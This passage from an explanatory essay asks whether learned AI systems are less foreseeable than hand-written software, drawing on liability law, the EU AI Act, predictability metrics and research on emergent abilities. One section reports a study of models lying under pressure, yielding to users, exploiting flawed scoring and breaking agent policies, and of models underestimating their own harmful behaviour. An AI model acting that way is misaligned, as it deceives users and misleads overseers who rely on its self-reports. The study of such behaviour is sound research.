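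Tesla only had to foresee that drivers who trusted Autopilot would look away on roads it could not handle, not that one of them would drop a phone. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and Tesla's surveys had found that many consumers took the name to mean that the car could drive itself. This fits Rane's first presumption well. However, the District Court for the Southern District of Florida also repeated that manufacturers do not insure the public against every foreseeable accident.

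In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. As Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* explains, that made its share about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jury rejected the claim that the driver alone was to blame, but it held Tesla responsible for only a third, so it is less accurate to say, as Rane does, that the jury found Tesla's attempt to blame him unconvincing. Tesla argued that the verdict would "chill innovation", as Fortune (2025) reported, but the judge upheld it in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict.

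The verdict does little to show whether learned systems need a separate legal standard, because a hand-written cruise control with the same name, advertising and lax checks on the driver would have raised nearly the same questions.

### How the European Union defines AI

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software" by the ability to infer, rather than by foreseeability. The Act covers systems that infer, from the input they receive, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In its guidelines, the European Commission calls this ability an "indispensable condition". It means more than working out an answer from an input, which a calculator can do. The Commission looks mainly at whether developers built the system with a technique that learns from data or reasons from knowledge that experts encoded, so a spam filter that learned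 from labeled emails counts as AI.

The guidelines describe four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition:

- **Aids to mathematical optimization.** These include programs that use machine learning to speed up a weather simulation or share out a satellite's bandwidth. The Commission considers that they do not go beyond basic data processing, and takes many years of established use as a sign of this.
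- **Basic data processing.** Ordinary spreadsheets and sales charts follow fixed instructions, without any learning, reasoning or modeling.
- **Classical heuristics.** The shop's minimax chess engine belongs here, because its rules of thumb come from people and not from data.
- **Simple predictions.** A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average may technically use machine learning, but a basic statistical rule can do the job.

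The Commission's general reason for excluding such systems is their limited capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their output autonomously. Unpredictability is not one of the criteria. The closest is "adaptiveness", the ability to keep learning during use, which can make a system give new results for the same input, but a system can count as AI without it. The chess engine is excluded even though its programmer cannot predict its moves, while an expert system can be included even if its programmer can read every rule.

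The boundary is also rather blurry. The guidelines mention logistic regression, a standard statistical method, when describing the first group, but a developer could use the same method to build a spam filter that learns from labeled emails. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay and simplify its requirements, but it did not propose changing the definition of an AI system.

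The Act imposes no duties for most systems that meet its definition of AI. But providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as many hiring tools, must identify the "reasonably foreseeable" risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The EU thus uses foreseeability to help decide what some AI developers must do, but not to decide what counts as AI, which depends on inference.

### Does the standard reward ignorance?

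Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots. The first tests its chatbot on a million conversations, finds three cases of dangerous medical advice, and releases it anyway. The second does not test its chatbot. When a customer gets hurt, the first company's records show that it knew about the danger. If liability depended only on what a company knew, the second company would have protected itself by not testing.

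In a 1932 negligence case, Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for losses in a storm their crews had not foreseen. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied them, but Hand ruled that this was no excuse, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. By the same reasoning, a company that skips an affordable test is responsible for what the test would have shown.

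It is hard to prove what a test would have shown, especially when the company has all the data. Rane's presumptions would shift the burden of proof to the company. Companies that test and publish would get some protection, and those that do not would be "fully exposed". Rane calls a deliberate failure to look "willful blindness". The presumptions would help the customer of the untested chatbot, but they also create some problems.

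Publishing a danger does not protect people who never hear of it. Rane suggests that a car company might bear less responsibility for an accident if it had shared data showing that its cars sometimes fail to avoid pedestrians, because sharing the data makes the harm more foreseeable. But the pedestrian is unlikely to have read the data. The idea works better in another of Rane's examples, in which a safety agency uses the data to keep the cars out of areas with pedestrians.

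Another problem is how much testing is enough. Rane asks companies to lay out the "full scope" of a model's behavior, which nobody can do for a system that accepts any text. By Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formula, finding no harm in a million randomly chosen conversations would not rule out a rate of about 3,000 harmful conversations per billion. No company can rebut the presumption if courts insist on the full scope, but accepting a good sample may leave some victims of rare failures without compensation.

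Strict liability avoids part of this problem, because a company pays for the harm a defect causes whether or not it looked for the defect, so testing can save it money. A new EU directive on product liability takes this approach to all software, learned or hand-written, sold after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence as a court requires, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company can generally defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not by showing that it never checked.

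Even so, records can be used against a company that keeps them. Tesla's logs of McGee's strikeouts became evidence that it had known about his misuse and done little to stop it. Tesla also told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist. An independent researcher recovered the data, and the judge penalized Tesla for "willful" violations, as Electrek reports. A company that had never recorded anything would have had no data to hide. Presumptions help counter this incentive not to keep records, but a direct legal duty to keep them would help more.

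Courts also judge foreseeability after the accident, when everyone knows what happened. People tend to overestimate how likely an event looked beforehand. Rane also cites research in which people rated a harm as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child. A careful developer may therefore seem careless in court. Her best protection would be a forecast she wrote before release, with supporting evidence and a probability that someone could later check.

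## How foreseeability can be measured

A developer's pre-release forecast is of little use unless someone can score it afterward. Suppose she gives an 80 percent chance that the online shop's model will handle a request correctly, and the model fails. That one failure shows little about her forecasting, since she expected failures in one out of five such cases. The average score across a thousand such forecasts shows more. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the best average score that a given group of forecasters could reach.

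### The unpredictability score

What the forecasters predict is a validity indicator, a measurable result of using the system, such as whether an answer was correct or a trip ended safely. In the simplest case, each use of the system has nothing to do with earlier ones, and the forecaster has to predict before seeing the output. The unpredictability score is then

Q(p, ℰ, F_b) = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ],

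where the minimum runs over every forecaster p̂ in the family F_b. The symbols mean:

- **i, s and u** are the instance (a trip or a question), the system and the user.
- **V** is the validity indicator, and **v** is the value it turns out to have. For a pass/fail indicator, v is 1 or 0.
- **p̂(V | i, s, u)** is the forecaster's probability for V, given the instance, the system and the user. The true probability is **p**, without the hat.
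- **S** is the rule that scores the forecast against what happened. Lower is better.
- **E** is the average over **ℰ**, the mix of instances, systems and users that come up in practice.
- **F_b** is a family of forecasters, and **b** is their budget of computing power, memory, time, data or parameters.

In other words, try every forecaster the budget allows, keep the one with the lowest average error, and report that error.

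S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. The absolute difference between forecast and result is not a proper scoring rule. Someone who believes a trip has a 62.5 percent chance of success expects an average difference of about 0.47 if she says so, but only 0.375 if she claims to be certain of success. Squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, removes the reward for exaggerating.

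A longer version of the formula adds the history of the system and its users and lets the forecaster predict months ahead. Scaling laws make this kind of longer-range prediction by forecasting a large model's average score from smaller models.

### Two cars with the same average

A pass/fail version of the paper's driving example shows how the score works. Suppose roads come in eight equally common grades, from straight to very winding. The first car completes every trip on the five straightest grades and fails every trip on the other three. The second car fails three trips in eight on every grade. Both cars complete 62.5 percent of their trips.

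A forecaster who knows only that rate can do no better than to say 0.625 every time. Her average Brier score for either car is

0.625 × (0.625 − 1)² + 0.375 × (0.625 − 0)² ≈ 0.234.

If she has a map that shows how winding each road is, she can forecast 1 for the first car on the five straightest grades of road and 0 on the rest. Her score for that car then falls to 0, or close to 0 if a few trips break the pattern. The map doesn't help her predict the second car, so her score there stays at 0.234.

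If the true chance of success is p and the forecaster says q, her expected Brier score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can shrink the first term by learning more or thinking harder, but she can't change the second. For the coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the second term is 0.7 × 0.3, which gives the floor of 0.21.

The second car's 0.234 may not be a floor of this kind. If all its failures happen when low sun shines into the camera, a forecaster who knows the time and direction of each trip can also get that score down to 0. Nobody can try every possible forecaster, so a measured score shows only that a system is at least that predictable.

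*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* compares ways of predicting whether AI agents would succeed in a competition to find rewards in a simulated arena. Lower scores mean better predictions. Always predicting the most common result scored 0.453, using the average success rate of all the agents scored 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. A trained predictor scored 0.154 when given the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and one of its coordinates. Adding every other available feature of the task improved the score only to 0.148.

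### Why the line depends on the budget

A forecaster with unlimited computing power and full information can calculate everything a deterministic system will do. If the result of using the system is also deterministic, the unpredictability score is 0. This is true of the sorting routine and the chess engine, and also of a language model whose seed, input and numerical conditions are fixed. At the other extreme, a forecaster with no budget has to give the same number every time, so even the first car looks unpredictable. The score therefore can't separate ordinary software from learned systems without a chosen budget, and changing the budget can move a system across the line.

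*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for predictors of language models' mistakes. Predictors may not see the model's output, so they can't run a copy of the model and present the result as a forecast. This restriction is easier to justify for a developer who wants to know whether to send a request to the model at all than for one who has time to run the model first and check the reply before anyone sees it.

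The choice of indicator can also reverse the expected ranking of the two kinds of system. Suppose the shop has a program that approves every refund claim. Anyone can predict its outputs, but predicting which approvals will be right requires working out which customers deserve a refund. The program's correctness may therefore be harder to predict than that of a language model that fails only on long messages. The paper makes the same point about a classifier that gives every input the same label.

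Averages cause a different problem when failures are rare. If a radiation machine injures one patient in 10,000, a forecaster who always gives a 99.99 percent chance of safety has an average Brier score of about 0.0001. By this measure the machine is far more predictable than the second car, although nobody can say which patient it will injure. One remedy is to compare the forecaster with someone who knows only the average rate:

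skill = 1 − (her Brier score) / (the Brier score of always stating the average rate).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and the forecaster who always says 99.99 percent has a skill of 0. *PredictaBoard* rescales scores using the same two reference points to compare models with different success rates.

### Predictable failure and the validity envelope

A low unpredictability score is not evidence of safety, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Good performance and predictability can also conflict, so looking for systems with both isn't quite enough. In the arena competition, an agent called Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one called Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict. Which agent is preferable depends on how bad an unexpected failure would be.

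A predictable system that sometimes fails can still be safe if people use it only where they expect it to succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls those conditions the validity envelope. It is the largest part of ℰ in which the expected validity is at least ω and the forecaster's average loss is at most σ. The user chooses both limits. If a passenger insists on certainty, the first car's envelope is the five straightest grades of road, which make up 62.5 percent of trips. The second car has no envelope for anyone who wants a 90 percent chance of arriving and knows only how winding the road is.

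The paper describes an early application to language models. A team used four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to convert messy data into a standard format. They also trained a small separate predictor to estimate the chance that each conversion would be right. By rejecting every case with an estimated chance of success below 1 percent, they avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost 1.5 percent of the correct answers.

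Pacchiardi and colleagues measured the envelope for 41 language models on more than 11,000 hard exam questions. They paired each model with twelve simple predictors that used only a question's text to estimate whether the model would answer it correctly. The envelope was the share of questions a user could keep if the model had to be right on at least 80, 90 or 95 percent of those kept. The best pairs did well at 80 percent, but that was a modest requirement because the best model answered 75 percent of all the questions correctly. The share dropped steeply at 90 percent and was close to zero for every pair at requirements above 95 percent. It was also lower on a set of tasks unlike those the predictors had learned from.

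By that standard, a shop that required its model to be right 99 percent of the time could have let it serve almost no customers. However, the predictors were deliberately basic, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. A better model or a better predictor enlarges the envelope, so a small envelope could reflect a weakness in either one.

### People as predictors

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players estimated the chance that OpenAI's GPT-4 would answer each of 28 questions correctly. The game scored them by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A player who always says 50 percent loses 0.69 on each question. According to Carlini's results page, the other players' average loss was higher than that on 26 of the 28 questions. The two exceptions were questions about the capital of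 France and integration by parts.

Most players may still have done at least as well as a coin, because log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence. A player who gives 1 percent to something that happens loses 4.6 on that question, and a minority of such players can make the average worse than a coin's. The questions ranged from chess moves to drawing a flag in code, and some had surprising answers. The game is better evidence that people were overconfident about GPT-4 than that they knew nothing about it.

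A model's explanations can help people predict its answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. For example, the follow-up to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might ask about a sports car instead. Participants then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, even if they thought it would be wrong. They did better when they could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, even though such explanations may not match the computation that produced the answer. Language models given a similar task also predicted better with explanations. A weaker model improved by about 30 percentage points, and a stronger one, which was already better at predicting without explanations, improved by about 15.

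Even without explanations, people judge what a model can do in consistent ways. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. Software could predict these judgments, but the models' failures did not follow the same pattern. As a result, when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it. A shopkeeper can reasonably trust a clerk with an easy complaint after seeing him handle a difficult one, but the same inference is much less safe with a language model.

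*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that human ratings of a question's difficulty predict well whether a model will answer it correctly, yet people make little use of difficulty when deciding which answers to reject. They might do better if they rated a question's difficulty before deciding whether to believe the answer.

Most users see only what a chatbot writes. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports an experiment in which 246 people read a chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits, including empathy, toxicity and flattery. They then talked to it and judged the same traits. Participants who also saw a chart of the traits, calculated from activity inside the network, made smaller errors and were less overconfident than those who had only an ordinary chat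 window. A chart that changed with every message helped more than a fixed one. The chatbot used a small open model, and the six traits are a tiny part of what a developer might want to foresee, but the experiment shows that people can predict a model better when they have information from inside it.

### Feeling able to predict

People's sense that they understand a system may have little to do with how well they predict it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire to measure this sense. Users rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", on a scale from 1 to 7.

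Schuff and colleagues tried it on 200 people with a program much closer to the sorting routine than to a language model. The program looks up a score for each word in a restaurant review, adds the scores, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. It makes systematic mistakes, such as labeling "Average food at best" as positive. Participants studied 20 examples, predicted the program's labels for new sentences, and then filled in the questionnaire. For some participants, the researchers had added random noise to the word scores.

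The noise made people's predictions clearly worse, but they rated the program just as predictable as before. Each noisy version had only 25 participants, so the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Across all 200 people, though, the simple correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A more flexible analysis found that people who felt more able to predict the program were right somewhat more often. People who trusted the program more were wrong more often.

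Explanations that highlighted the important words in color also made the program seem more predictable than bar charts of the same information did, but they did not improve participants' predictions. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for knowledge of the program. An earlier test used an imaginary program that sorted colored shapes into classes A and B. Participants had no opinions of their own to rely on there, and their ratings did change with how predictable the program was.

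This weakens a common argument for the dividing line, which is that programmers know what their own code will do. AECL's engineer reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not give an overdose. Programmers' confidence in their code needs testing in the same way as confidence about a language model.

### Models as predictors of themselves

A language model assigns a probability to every token it produces, and these probabilities can be used to predict whether it will succeed. On the data-conversion task, GPT-3's confidence predicted success slightly better than the separate predictor did. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.122 for the smallest version to 0.096 for the largest, compared with 0.144 to 0.125 for the separate predictor. But the user has to run the model to get its confidence, so this method can't be used to avoid running requests that will fail.

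A model's confidence is a good forecast of whether it is right only if it is calibrated, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that training on human preferences made GPT-4's calibration significantly worse. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and found that their stated confidence hardly tracked whether they were right. People's ratings of how difficult and how feasible each prediction was tracked the models' accuracy fairly well.

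Predicting whether one answer is right is a much narrower task than predicting conduct. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer when a user disagreed, discriminate between people, or lie under pressure. They measured how often the models did these things in nine sets of tests. They scored each forecast by its correlation with the measured rates, which shows whether the forecast identified the situations in which the behavior was more common.

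Given only a description of the situation, the models made predictions about themselves that had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. Showing them their own record in other situations raised this to 0.19, and showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, the correlation was 0.28. The best predictor was the average measured behavior of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53.

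When asked how often it would give in to a user who wrongly disputed its answers, one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, estimated 0 percent for every subject. It actually did give in, more often on some subjects than others. For harmful behaviors, models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Three leading models of 2026, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones, though the study could not rule out a small improvement.

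Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text and apply it to themselves. A single answer depends on one computation, which may contain some trace of how reliable the answer is, but a tendency to give in to users appears only over many conversations, and no single computation has to represent it. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the recorded behavior, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behavior.

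The other models' average also predicts less well when models behave differently from one another. It did very well on tests where models behave alike, with a correlation of 0.89 for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. But the correlation was −0.09 on one of the tests of whether agents break the policies they work under, where models differ a good deal. A developer whose new model has an unusual tendency to break rules would learn nothing about that tendency from the record of its competitors.

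### Separate trained predictors

A separate predictor can be trained on a model's whole record of successes and failures. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a model should fail on a question that demands more of some ability than the model has. Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields and how unusual the question is. A question that needs no logical reasoning scores 0 on that scale, and the most demanding questions score 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers added a nineteenth number for how hard it is to guess the answer. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a predictor to estimate that model's chance of success on a question from the 19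 numbers.

The researchers measured the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 when entire benchmarks were held back. The estimates were also well calibrated, with an average error of one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks.

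More computing power does not always produce a better predictor. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the text of the question. This took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it had to predict, whereas the predictor with 19 numbers took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the work of rating the questions. The two did equally well on familiar tasks, but the fine-tuned model scored only 0.69 on new benchmarks. Another predictor, which averaged numerical codes for the words in the question, fell from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing, apparently because it had learned features of the old benchmarks that were unrelated to difficulty.

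An AUROC of 0.75 is useful for deciding which questions to send to a more expensive model. It would be a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because when the predictor compares a success with a failure, it ranks the failure higher one time in four. The predictors also estimated whether answers to test questions would be correct, not whether they would cause harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for safety, but that would first require working out which features of a request make harm more likely.

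*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to predicting what models do. It fits a statistical observer that infers a model's beliefs from some of its responses and uses those beliefs to predict other responses. For example, the observer can predict a decision from the probabilities the model gave. For highly capable models, it put the actions in the right order in 80 to 95 percent of cases across three subject areas. In those tests the observer had already been given decisions of the same kind, which helps a great deal and which a developer worried about an unprecedented decision would not have.

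No kind of predictor was best in every test. On a data-conversion task, a model's own confidence did better than a separate predictor. But when two models both read a record of one model's behavior, the other model made better forecasts, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. Most of the other results can't be compared directly because the studies used different questions and different measures. Hong and Roth counted correct guesses, Carlini used log loss, Blandfort and Pawar used correlations, and Zhou and colleagues used AUROC.

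### An experiment with both kinds of system

To test whether learned systems are less foreseeable than ordinary software, someone would have to measure both in the same way. Suppose the online shop wants to sort reviews into positive and negative, and could use either the word-adding program or a language model. An experiment could compare the two as follows.

1. Assemble a few dozen pairs like this one, each with a hand-written and a learned system that do the same job. Include awkward cases, such as an old payroll program that dozens of people have patched and a delivery-time model with only three learned numbers.
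2. Choose what to predict. Correctness alone won't do, because working payroll software is nearly always right, and matching it with a model that fails on one case in five would mean choosing a broken payroll program. Forecasters should therefore also predict the output in broad terms, such as whether a review will come out as positive, on cases chosen so that both systems give each answer about half the time.
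3. Recruit the developers, some independent programmers and a separate trained predictor. Give them the same budget for every system, say eight hours, 1,000 past cases and everything the developer has, including the source code or the parameters. Do not let them run the system on the test cases.
4. Test the forecasts on 1,000 cases like the past ones and on 1,000 that differ from them, such as reviews in another language.
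5. Run every case 20 times with different seeds, to estimate how much of the error is a floor that no forecaster could beat. (A related measure splits a model's own errors into consistent mistakes and inconsistency between runs.)
6. Compare the skill scores, and repeat the comparison with a tenth of the budget and with ten times as much.

If forecasters showed more skill with the ordinary programs at every budget, the dividing line would be well supported. If the two groups' scores largely overlapped, asking how foreseeable a particular system is would be better than asking whether it learned its behavior. If a gap appeared only on the unfamiliar cases, it would suggest that the groups differ mainly in how they behave outside the conditions people tested.

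Giving forecasters "everything the developer has" helps them more with ordinary software than with a language model. In eight hours, a programmer can read source code and learn a lot from it, but she can't do much with billions of parameters. A critic might call the comparison biased against the language model. A defender of the dividing line would answer that the experiment should measure this difference.

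None of these studies has made the comparison. Schuff and colleagues came closest to covering the ordinary software half, since their participants predicted the labels of a hand-written program. Hong and Roth's participants did something similar for GPT-4. But Schuff's participants had studied 20 examples of the program's behavior, while Hong and Roth's saw one earlier answer at a time, so the difference between their results would reflect the two experiments more than the two kinds of system.

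## Whether developers can foresee what a larger model will be able to do

The forecasters in those studies could learn from the record of an existing system. A company deciding whether to pay for a larger model has no such record, because nobody has trained the model yet. This seldom matters with ordinary software. If the online shop's developer moves her programs to a computer ten times as fast, the sorting routine will sort faster, and the chess engine will look further ahead and win more games, but neither will gain an unrelated ability. Some language models, however, answered questions in Persian no better than chance when they were small but clearly better than chance at larger sizes, although their training did not explicitly include the task.

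### Predicting the loss

Before training a model, developers can predict fairly well what its loss will be. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each token based on the ones before it, and its loss is the average log loss over all the tokens. Carlini used the same log loss to score people's forecasts about GPT-4.

As models grow, their loss usually falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common formula, which in simpler letters is

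loss = E + G/pᵃ + K/dᵇ,

where p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that developers estimate from small models, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. If a were 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters would have half as much loss from the second term.

Developers can train many small models because each one takes little compute. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, grows with the number of parameters times the amount of training data. If developers increase both in proportion, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with four million. They may need many runs, though. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not see a reliable curve, and they needed 256 to get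 an accurate one. Estimates from separate sets of runs agreed near the sizes tested but diverged far beyond them.

The loss is predictable partly because it averages over many kinds of text. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum. If a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent instead of 10, its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000022. The loss curve still looks smooth, even though the model has learned to add. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared predicting a specific ability to predicting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than predicting it for a whole season.

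### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave addition as one example of an ability that appears abruptly as models grow. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Another example was MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects with four possible answers each, so guessing would score about 25 percent. DeepMind's model Gopher scored below 30 percent at every size under 6 billion parameters, but 60 percent at 280 billion. They warned that harmful abilities could appear as abruptly as these harmless ones.

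In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not, which they called emergent. Typically, scores stay close to chance as models grow, then climb well above it. Someone who had seen only the smaller models' scores would have had no reason to expect the climb.

Even developers who know a model well can misjudge what a larger one will be able to do. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it was given one example. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or how they had trained it, and suggested trying a different kind of network. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters.

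The size at which an ability appears can change. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower it. In one case, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models of a different design.

They also raised an objection to their own graphs, that steady progress on the parts of a long answer can look like a sudden jump if only a completely correct answer counts. In six of the tests, the loss on the correct answers improved even while the scores stayed flat. They thought strict scoring could not be the whole explanation, because scores also jumped on tests where a model only had to choose an answer. And they could not tell from the improving loss at what model size a jump would come.

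### How the scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring explained most of it. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all n tokens are right is then qⁿ. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Answers completely right | Average number of wrong tokens |
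|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, but the share of completely right answers rises more than eightfold. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token would get about one answer in a thousand completely right. On a 200-question test, it would have an 82 percent chance of scoring zero and seeming to have no ability.

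Schaeffer and colleagues admitted that tokens are not really independent, but their predictions held up when they tested GPT-3 and related models on arithmetic. The models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when only perfect answers counted, but they improved smoothly with size when the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With a much larger set of sums, even the smallest model got some completely right.

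Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way, because only the option with the highest probability counts. If the correct option goes from 24 to 26 percent while a wrong one falls from 26 to 24, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under either multiple-choice scoring or exact matching. For the Google model LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score instead. They also made a simple image network appear to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct pictures, by counting only reconstructions that were accurate enough.

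This is good evidence that many of the jumps came from the scoring, but the score can be hard to forecast even when per-token accuracy improves smoothly. A developer could predict the per-token accuracy and raise it to the tenth power. If she predicts 0.95 and may be off by 0.02 either way, the share of completely right answers could be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent.

The all-or-nothing score is also often the one people care about. If the shop's model has to copy a ten-digit order number, getting nine digits right is no use to the customer. A program for breaking into a computer may fail because of a single wrong line. A developer could see from the smooth measure that an ability is emerging, but she would still have to work out when it will become useful.

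### Thresholds and lucky training runs

Some jumps remain even when researchers use smooth measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave each up to 12 tests. When they plotted scores against loss instead of size, small and large models lay on the same curves. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and math word problems in the two languages, no model did better than chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2.

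To check whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues looked at the probability that models gave to the right option on the two exams, which also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score was less clear, because it began to improve before the loss fell that far. But this version of the score adds up the squared errors for all the options, so it can improve without the model learning anything about the right one. A model that gives the right option 25 percent and one wrong option 75 percent scores 1.125. If it gives all four options 25 percent, it is still guessing, but its score improves to 0.75.

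Abilities that appear once loss falls below a threshold are partly foreseeable. Someone who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had little evidence that the abilities would appear. But once one model had crossed the threshold, a developer using the same data could use the scaling law for loss to estimate which others would cross it too. The 2.2 figure depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens, so it won't apply to other developers' models.

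Random differences between training runs can also make scores jump suddenly as models get larger. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models on addition, varying only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many sizes, the scores split into a high group and a low group, with few in between. Suppose that lucky runs score 95 percent, unlucky ones score 5, and the chance of a lucky run rises from 10 to 50 to 90 percent over three sizes. The average score then rises fairly evenly, from 14 to 50 to 86 percent, but a developer who trains one model of each size may well see 5, 5 and 95. Zhao and colleagues could make improvement on the same task look either smooth or sudden by choosing different seeds.

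In this case a developer can at best forecast the odds that a larger model will have an ability. That is a problem for companies that can afford only one training run at the largest size, though results from small models trained on addition do not show that luck matters as much at that size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that smooth measures remove some but not all of the jumps. A year later, van Duijn and colleagues still described the suddenness of such jumps as contested.

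### How often test scores follow the loss

Even without a jump, a test score may not follow the loss closely enough for anyone to extrapolate it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tests from an earlier study that had related the two. In the best case, a test score y follows

y = a · exp(c · x) + b,

where x measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the tests, or 39 percent, fitted a curve of this kind closely. On the other 28, scores fell as the models got better at predicting text, rose and then fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

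The result could also depend on details that seem minor. To compare models trained on different data, researchers must measure their loss on the same sample of text. On one test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on the C4 dataset when that sample was ordinary web text, but more slowly when it was computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

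The 39 percent figure does not measure the share of abilities that developers can foresee. A score that gets steadily worse as models grow counts as irregular here, but it may be easy to forecast. A curve can also fit every existing model and still fail to predict a change in direction at the next size. The figure comes from a single set of tests and models, and Lourie and colleagues expected that better techniques might make such forecasts more reliable. It is still a good reason for developers to check whether a test follows the usual curve before relying on it.

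### Equal loss and equal ability

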